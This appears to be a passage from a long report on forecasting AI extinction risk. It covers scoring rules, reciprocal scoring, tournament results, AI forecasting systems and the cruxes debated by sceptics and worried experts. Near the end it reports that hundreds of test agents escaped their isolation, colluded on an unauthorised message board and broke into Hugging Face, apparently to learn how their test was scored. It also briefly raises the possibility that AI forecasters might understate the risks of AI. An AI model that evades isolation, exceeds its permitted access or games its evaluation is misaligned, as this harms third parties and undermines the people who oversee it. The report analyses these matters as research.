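where f is the forecast, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. It has no upper limit, and anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty.

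Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports f, her expected Brier score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is lowest when f equals p. Near zero, though, the incentive is very weak. Someone who believes 3% and reports 0% makes her expected score worse by only 0.0009, on a scale from 0 to 1.

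### What survival to 2100 would show

The table scores two forecasts of extinction by AI, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.

| What happens by 2100 | Brier score of 0.38% | Brier score of 3% | Log score of 0.38% | Log score of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extinction-level event from AI | 0.00001 | 0.0009 | 0.004 | 0.030 |
| An extinction-level event from AI | 0.992 | 0.941 | 5.57 | 3.51 |

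If people survive, the lower forecast will score better, but by only about 0.027 on the logarithmic score. Survival is 1.027 times as likely under the lower forecast as under the higher one (0.9962/0.97), and the difference in score is the natural logarithm of that ratio. Someone who initially considered the two forecasts equally likely to be right should therefore raise the probability that the lower one is right from 50% to 50.7%.

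To reach odds of 20 to 1, the evidence has to add up to ln(20), or about 3.0. At 0.027 per question, that takes about 112 independent questions of this kind, all ending in survival. The tournament's question covered 78 years, so 112 of them in succession would take more than 8,700 years. If the 3% forecast were right each time, humanity would have about a 3% chance of surviving to the end of the test. No one would be alive to record an extinction, though a single one would favor the higher forecast as strongly as 78 survivals favor the lower one.

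The tournament's forecasts for 2030 are even harder to separate. Superforecasters put the risk at 0.0001% and AI experts at 0.02%, so it would take about 15,000 such periods without extinction to reach the same odds. Forecasts are easier to separate only when they are much further apart. If somebody builds a superintelligence and people are still here decades later, that outcome will favor a forecast of 0.38% for that situation over one of 90% by about ten to one.

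Prizes add another problem, because an organiser can pay the winner only if people survive, and in that case the lowest forecast always scores best. A forecaster who cares only about the money should say 0% whatever she believes, so the scoring rule is no longer proper. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* concludes that this probably doesn't explain the low figures in 2022. Most of the prize money was for other things, including forecasts of smaller disasters on the way to extinction and guesses about what other participants would say.

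### Paying people to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into two separate teams. Each forecaster's prize depends on how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, her best plan is to do the same.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other's answers can also succeed without careful work. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Whichever answer they share, none of them would gain by changing it alone. Only the 500 million answer remains stable if everybody knows that at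 least one of the three always does the careful work, and if all three expect such work to lead to the same answer.

Careful work probably does not lead everyone to the same answer about AI. Participants in the tournament spent months on the question, and the two groups' final estimates still differed by a factor of eight.

Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model. With its weights written out in full, a forecaster should report

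f = (αT + πM) / (α + π)

where T is her best estimate of the truth, M is what she expects the others to say, α is how much she cares about being right, and π is the size of the prize for matching the others. Suppose she believes 20%, expects the others to say 1%, and gives the prize three times the weight of the truth. She should then report 5.75%, which is neither her own belief nor her guess about theirs. In the model this conflict never arises, because it assumes that everyone's information is unbiased, so her best guess about the truth is also her best guess about the others. But if they all shared a bias, they would agree on a wrong number and all collect the prize.

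The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast outcomes such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather less than four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third received prizes at random. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the third. On a fuller measure that used each person's whole range of forecasts, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better.

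This is good evidence that people can forecast accurately by trying to match accurate forecasters. Superforecasters were the most accurate people in the study, so matching them meant getting closer to the truth. Nobody knows whether they are accurate about extinction, and if they aren't, people who match their forecasts will repeat their errors.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the tournament participants who were best at reciprocal scoring, which means predicting other participants' forecasts, gave unusually low estimates of extinction. The top AI experts' own estimates were far below the median they had to predict, so the best scorers weren't simply repeating their guesses about the others. But people who think like the majority may find it easier to predict, and reciprocal scoring gives no credit to a participant who notices a danger that everyone else missed.

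Karger and colleagues answer that last worry by pointing out that if each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. This reasoning seems right for something like a newspaper article in an uncommon language. But it doesn't help someone whose argument the other team has already heard and wrongly rejected, and disagreements about AI are often of this sort.

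### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Few of the long-range forecasts made decades ago are easy to score. Open Philanthropy found that they were often too imprecise to judge, or depended on figures that nobody reliably collects any more.

The best exception is *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock, whose later research identified the superforecasters, asked small groups of specialists and other well-informed people which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which countries' borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

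The nuclear specialists were more accurate than the other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. When they gave a country a better than even chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. Over 10 and 25 years they also clearly beat a simple rule that gave every country the true average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance. The specialists on borders had no such advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for non-specialists. Errors on borders also grew two and a half times as fast with time as errors on nuclear weapons.

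Some people can forecast some political events 25 years ahead, and a specialist's knowledge can help, so long-range forecasting isn't always worthless. But only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also say that they chose easy questions in "a placid period of history".

They also left out anything with less than a 5% chance of changing in 25 years, because such questions would have been too easy. A question about extinction would have been excluded for this reason. Participants had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, giving zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. Forecasts of 0.38% and 3% would both have been recorded as zero, as were 65% of all answers.

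The 1997 group also forecast the use of nuclear weapons in combat, which is closer to extinction because it hadn't happened since 1945:

| Average forecast, made in 1997 | Within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Other forecasters | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

No one used a nuclear weapon by 2022, so the specialists have the better scores so far. These scores don't help us forecast the rest of the century, because the two groups gave almost the same answers for 50 and 100 years.

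Their answers can be checked for consistency, though consistent answers can still be wrong. If the risk stays constant, an 11% chance over 25 years becomes 1 − 0.89⁴, or 37%, over a century, close to the specialists' 40%. The other forecasters' 18% becomes 55%, well above the 42% they gave. The study found the same pattern in the proliferation forecasts, where the more accurate specialists also came closer to adding up risk correctly over time.

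The ranking also depends heavily on one event. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' Brier score on these questions would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73. The specialists, who had the better record, would have scored worse even though their reasoning was the same. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend the logarithmic score for disasters, since it penalizes tiny probabilities much more heavily if the event happens. That is sensible for nuclear war, because people would survive to calculate the scores, but nobody could do so after human extinction.

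### How the 2022 forecasts have done so far

The tournament's short-range questions are starting to provide a record of the forecasters' accuracy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

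| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by 3.7 to 1, which is as much evidence as about 50 survivals would provide for the superforecasters on extinction. Together, the four results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent. But a single mistake about how fast language models would improve could explain all four, so the real figure must be much lower.

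All of this evidence concerns the speed of AI progress, and a forecaster who underestimates that speed can still be right that AI won't kill everyone. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Perhaps the experts expected more from new technology in general, which happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate.

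Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two very simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The Institute explains that many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Anyone who always predicts that no disaster will occur will score well on such questions until a disaster happens.

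The Institute also checked whether participants' accuracy correlated with their estimates of the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens the case for trusting the low estimates of people who were good at predicting other forecasters' answers, since people who were good at predicting events gave no lower estimates than anyone else. However, the test covered only 38 questions over three years, so it could have missed a modest correlation.

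More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

### AI models that forecast catastrophe

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which asks AI models for the probability of various disasters. According to the Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses four of the most capable models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each model searches the web, then gives its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources, according to the Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The Institute uses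 the median of the four forecasts as the headline figure and repeats the exercise every week.

The main AI question is about a global catastrophe with AI as the immediate cause, not extinction. On 10 September the medians were 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The medians for 2050 and 2100 are well above the 2% and 5% that LEAP's human experts gave a few months earlier.

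The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from Opus 5's 1.5% to GPT-6 Astra's 7.5%, with a median of 6%. Because that median is the average of the middle two forecasts, both of those must be at least 4.5%. Three of the models were therefore fairly close together, with Opus 5 far below them. A fivefold gap between models that can all read the same websites is a reason not to treat the 12.3% figure as accurate to a tenth of a percentage point.

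AIRO also asks each model how much the risk would change if AI improved faster over the next six months than the model forecasts. When the models assumed results at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, their estimates for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. These answers need more caution than the others because, according to Astral Codex Ten, tests about a year ago found that AI models were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

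### What parity with superforecasters means

The Forecasting Research Institute takes these forecasts seriously mainly because AI models now do very well on short-range questions. In July 2026 its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters on the Institute's own test. De Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that parity here means the two are statistically indistinguishable. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI is now close to human performance, but he compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

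Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, is less impressed. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that many of the questions are about data-rich subjects, where AI is strongest. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but its criticisms of the test's design don't depend on its motives. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concludes that none was rigorous enough to rule out chance or leakage, in which a model comes across the answer it is supposed to be predicting.

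If the models are as good as superforecasters, their estimates of extinction risk would deserve about as much trust as a superforecaster's. It would still be unclear whether that skill extends to a century, because the tournament found no link between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-term risk.

AI may also be unusually hard to forecast. Astral Codex Ten notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, which the blog counts among their failures. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which may be the wrong method for a technology that keeps doing things for the first time. Some researchers instead think these underestimates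 were all one mistake, which forecasters needn't repeat.

### Whether a model's opinion is independent

There are good reasons to doubt that the models reached their figures independently of human estimates, which would make agreement or disagreement between the two less informative. Their training data include the surveys, the essays and the arguments about them, and AIRO's models can look up the latest figures as they work. Their medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100 are all close to the 0.35%, 5% and 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave for nearly the same event in 2022. That may be a coincidence, but a model that started from those results and adjusted them slightly would produce similar numbers.

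Models may pick up other people's errors too. The Institute's announcement of AIRO describes Dario Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction, which is probably a misreading. A model searching for expert opinion could easily find that sentence and rely on it.

Short-range questions give some idea of how much AI forecasters add to what people already think, which nobody can test for extinction. For some of ForecastBench's questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten that price, once you allow for how many were tested. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) is more encouraging. The AI system it describes did worse than the market on a difficult set of questions, but combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the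 market alone, so its forecasts must have contained information that the price didn't reflect.

The four models aren't independent of each other either, since they come from just two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and have probably learned from much of the same text. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

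independent ones. With four models and a correlation of 0.8, that comes to about 1.2. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, because at that correlation even a thousand would be worth only 1.25.

These AI forecasters are also estimating the risk from systems like themselves. Their makers train them in how to talk about AI risk, and a model with dangerous goals would have a reason to report a low number. Human panels don't have this problem, though there is no sign that it affected AIRO.

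Researchers could test an AI model's long-range forecasting by removing everything it knows about modern events and asking it to predict them. Astral Codex Ten calls this the dream experiment. It could show in months, rather than 50 years, whether AI models can forecast wars or inventions 50 years ahead. It would be far less useful for extinction, because humanity survived the whole period being predicted, so a model that always gave extinction a 0% chance would get a perfect score.

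## Why forecasters still disagree after debate, and what would move them

Forecasters can't wait until 2100 to see whose predictions were accurate, but they can argue until one side finds a mistake. Rosenberg and colleagues designed their 2023 study to let them do so.

### Eight weeks of argument

Critics of the 2022 tournament explained its results by saying that the superforecasters had never heard the best arguments that AI is dangerous. So Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given extinction by AI less than a 1% chance in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The 11 participants who were worried about AI were mostly AI safety researchers, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

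The participants debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls, they had to summarise each other's views and then look for a "crux", an event by 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six said they had done so because governments and the public began to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. By the end, the two groups' estimates nearly overlapped, with the least worried member of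 the worried group at 2.4% and the most worried sceptic at 2%.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, since each group could list most of the other's best arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that when the sceptics summarised the worried group's case, they left out its first argument, that survival requires many things to go right.

The groups also disagreed widely about a catastrophe that need not kill everyone. When asked for the probability that AI kills more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, the worried group gave a median of 32% and the sceptics gave 1%, so they weren't arguing mainly about whether AI could kill the last survivors in remote places.

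### A talk that moved newcomers

An hour's discussion had more effect on an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on his book with Yudkowsky, the physics lecturer Greg Kestin put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Soares and Kestin, compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after it. Their median estimate for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, if companies develop AI largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

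Most people gave the same answer both times, but 29 raised their answer and six lowered it. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their answer and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their answer and two lowered it.

The audience had chosen to come, and only about half of the 180 people there completed both surveys. Another 40 answered only the first, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the results exaggerate the shift. The study also had no comparison group, so a good talk by a sceptic might have moved the same newcomers the other way. The study is better evidence that people change their views when they first hear an argument than that their new views are more accurate. The participants in the 2023 collaboration had mostly heard the arguments already.

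### The crux that would narrow the gap most

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The one expected to reduce disagreement most was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find that leading AI models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory.

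Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with two participants, whom they call Blake and Yael:

| | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, from the worried group | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A positive finding would push the two further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They would move closer only if METR found nothing. Blake puts the chance of a positive finding at 15% and Yael at 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds implies about 22%. With that probability, the expected gap after the answer is known is 21.7 points, about one point smaller than it is now. The published reduction is 1.2 points, about 5% of the gap, apparently because the researchers measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

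Even that small improvement assumes that Blake is right about the chance of a positive finding. A consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to lower her estimate on average, because she would have lowered it already. If the chance is 31.5%, as Yael thinks, the average gap stays at 22.7 points. For the same reason, a sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that new evidence will raise their estimate to 1%. So it isn't surprising that nobody found a question that both sides expected to resolve their disagreement.

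Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more. For the worried group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If those researchers did, the worried group's median would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate. The median person in each group would learn nothing about the risk from some popular topics, such as a US law requiring tests before release or American economic growth averaging 4% a year.

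### Bad outcomes over a thousand years

The groups came much closer on the broader question about the next thousand years, which also counted the loss of half the population and very low well-being. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when the first of these outcomes would happen:

| Period | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
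| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The first row lets us separate the effect of the broader outcomes from that of the later deadline. Adding the other bad outcomes while keeping the deadline at 2100 cuts the ratio between the groups from more than 160 to less than five. Extending the deadline then cuts it to 1.3, with totals of 40% and 30%.

However, hardly any of the sceptics' 7.6% comes from extinction. They gave 4% to people using AI to make life miserable (for example, through a surveillance state), 2.5% to AI making life miserable without anyone intending it, and 1% to the loss of half the population. Their medians for the three kinds of extinction add up to about 0.05%. The sceptics' 30% could therefore consist mostly of futures in which billions of people live badly, so it doesn't show that the two groups agree about extinction over any period.

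The two groups also disagree about when, if ever, AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

### What each side thinks needs proving

Both groups expected very powerful AI by 2100, but they differed on how the world would respond. The sceptics saw a 20% chance that someone would develop such AI but that it would not spread widely, either because it cost too much or because people decided against it. The worried group put the chance at 4%. Several sceptics also argued that people would shut down systems that had begun to do harm, and that robots would lag well behind software.

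The sceptics and the worried group also disagreed about who bore the burden of proof. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that humans, after hundreds of thousands of years, would die out within decades. The worried group thought it more extraordinary to claim that humans would survive alongside something cleverer, since many large animals died out after humans arrived.

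One worried participant pointed out that this affects the arithmetic. Suppose the outcome depends on three independent steps, each with an even chance of going wrong. Someone who thinks extinction requires all three to go wrong gets a 12.5% chance of extinction, while someone who thinks survival requires all three to go right gets 87.5%. They agree on the odds of each step and disagree only about what happens when some go right and others go wrong.

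Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about whether the worried group relies too much on long chains of theory. One thought the group had no choice, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will come. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is a very bad sign. That failure is a good reason for the worried group to be less confident, but it is weaker evidence than the second reader claimed, because the superforecasters earned their records on short-range questions.

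### Measuring what a question is worth

To rank possible cruxes, researchers calculate each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to improve her logarithmic score. Suppose her probability of extinction is p now and would be q after a particular answer. The information in that answer is

q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of the question is the average over its possible answers, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

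Ruth, the invented forecaster from the first section, puts the chance of an extinction-level event by 2100 at 4%. Suppose she sees a 20% chance that some warning sign appears by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 12%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 2%. These two estimates are consistent with her current one, because 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 2% = 4%.

| Answer | Chance | New estimate | Information, using base-10 logarithms |
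|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 12% | 0.0240 |
| No | 80% | 2% | 0.0028 |

The question's value is 0.2 × 0.0240 + 0.8 × 0.0028, or about 0.007. Knowing for certain whether extinction would happen would be worth 0.073 to her, so this question is worth 9.6% of the maximum. A question about an alarming event is worth little if the forecaster thinks the event is very unlikely. If she gave the sign only a 1% chance of appearing, but would still raise her estimate to 12% if it did, the question would be worth only 0.3% of the maximum.

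McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used this measure to look for better questions. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause the population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, then named events that would change it substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Some of these events were conditional on earlier ones, so the answers formed a branching tree. The researchers turned them into 75 questions precise enough to judge, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their forecasts. These were the highest scores:

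| Question | Average share of the maximum value |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away many people's money, votes or freedom of movement in some country by 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning by 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers have to try to disable an AI by 2050 after it seeks power | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible by 2030 | 1.37% |

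The researchers compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions, the best of which scored 0.28%. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

With only eight raters, all fairly sceptical about AI risk, the exact ranking doesn't mean much. But the list does suggest that a government waiting for the evidence these superforecasters would learn most from would get it very late, after AI had already killed large numbers of people. The specialists cared more than the superforecasters about whether anyone had succeeded in aligning AI.

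### What faster progress would change

The LEAP panel's 2026 forecasts of a global catastrophe caused by AI show how much its experts think the speed of progress matters. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
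|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than 12 for 2030. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk of global catastrophe this century to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow scenario. Forecasters on both sides said faster progress would leave less time to adapt, though some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity died.

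Speed could therefore explain a fivefold disagreement about catastrophe by 2100 between two people who otherwise think like the median LEAP expert, but it can't easily explain the gap of more than 160-fold in the 2023 study. Speed might matter more for extinction than for the less extreme outcome in LEAP's question, but Rosenberg and colleagues also tested its effect directly. They asked about world output growing by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, which has never happened and would probably require very powerful AI. The worried group gave this a 43% chance and the sceptics 2%. If it happened, the sceptics' median for existential catastrophe would rise to 0.5% and the worried group's would be 26%, still about 50 times as high.

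Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some of the eight argued that an economy could grow that fast only if its AI were under control.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Since then, an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has provided what looks like the kind of evidence the sceptics asked for. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July 2026. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that a large group of its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. METR published its investigation in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about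 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

The table compares the break-in with four of the 2023 cruxes, all with deadlines around 2030. The last two columns give each group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the crux is met.

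| Crux | Does the break-in meet it? | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can plan its own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off | Not by itself | 25% | 1% |
| Developers try to disable or destroy an AI that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | Arguably | 30% | 0.2% |
| AI causes more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | No | 32% | 0.25% |
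| At least half of the ten costliest cyberattacks rely on AI, and a breach kills or injures at least 100 people | No | 21% | 0.12% |

The second crux comes closest to being met, because its list of power-seeking behaviour includes hacking by an AI on its own initiative. But containing a group of agents isn't obviously the same as disabling the AI system they run on. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also paused some of its training for two weeks, which isn't the same either. The sceptics said in advance that their median would be 0.2% if this crux were met and 0.12% if it were not. The worried group's median would be 30% instead of about 18%, so the groups would end up further apart if judges accepted that the break-in met the crux.

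Another crux was whether AI would solve one of several famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Problems, by 2030. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Problems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). If the result is a full solution and holds up, it meets the crux, but neither group's forecast would change much. The sceptics' median would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the worried group's would be 20%, which is lower than if AI had failed (about 24%).

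There seems to be no follow-up on how the 22 participants interpreted the break-in, but their 2023 comments on the METR crux suggest how they might. One sceptic wrote that an AI might only just have the three abilities, that it needn't harm anyone, and that the discovery would lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Someone who thinks this way could see the break-in as a badly contained test that people noticed and stopped. Some members of the worried group thought a positive finding would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would be reassured that testers had caught the problem in time. OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended, so this case offers less reassurance.

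METR's conclusion about the agents' aim doesn't settle the disagreement. A sceptic can say that agents curious about their score have shown no wish for power. A worried reader can reply that an ordinary goal was enough to lead hundreds of them to attack a company, roughly as instrumental convergence predicts. The METR crux would be a better test because it also covers whether AI can keep running when people try to switch it off.
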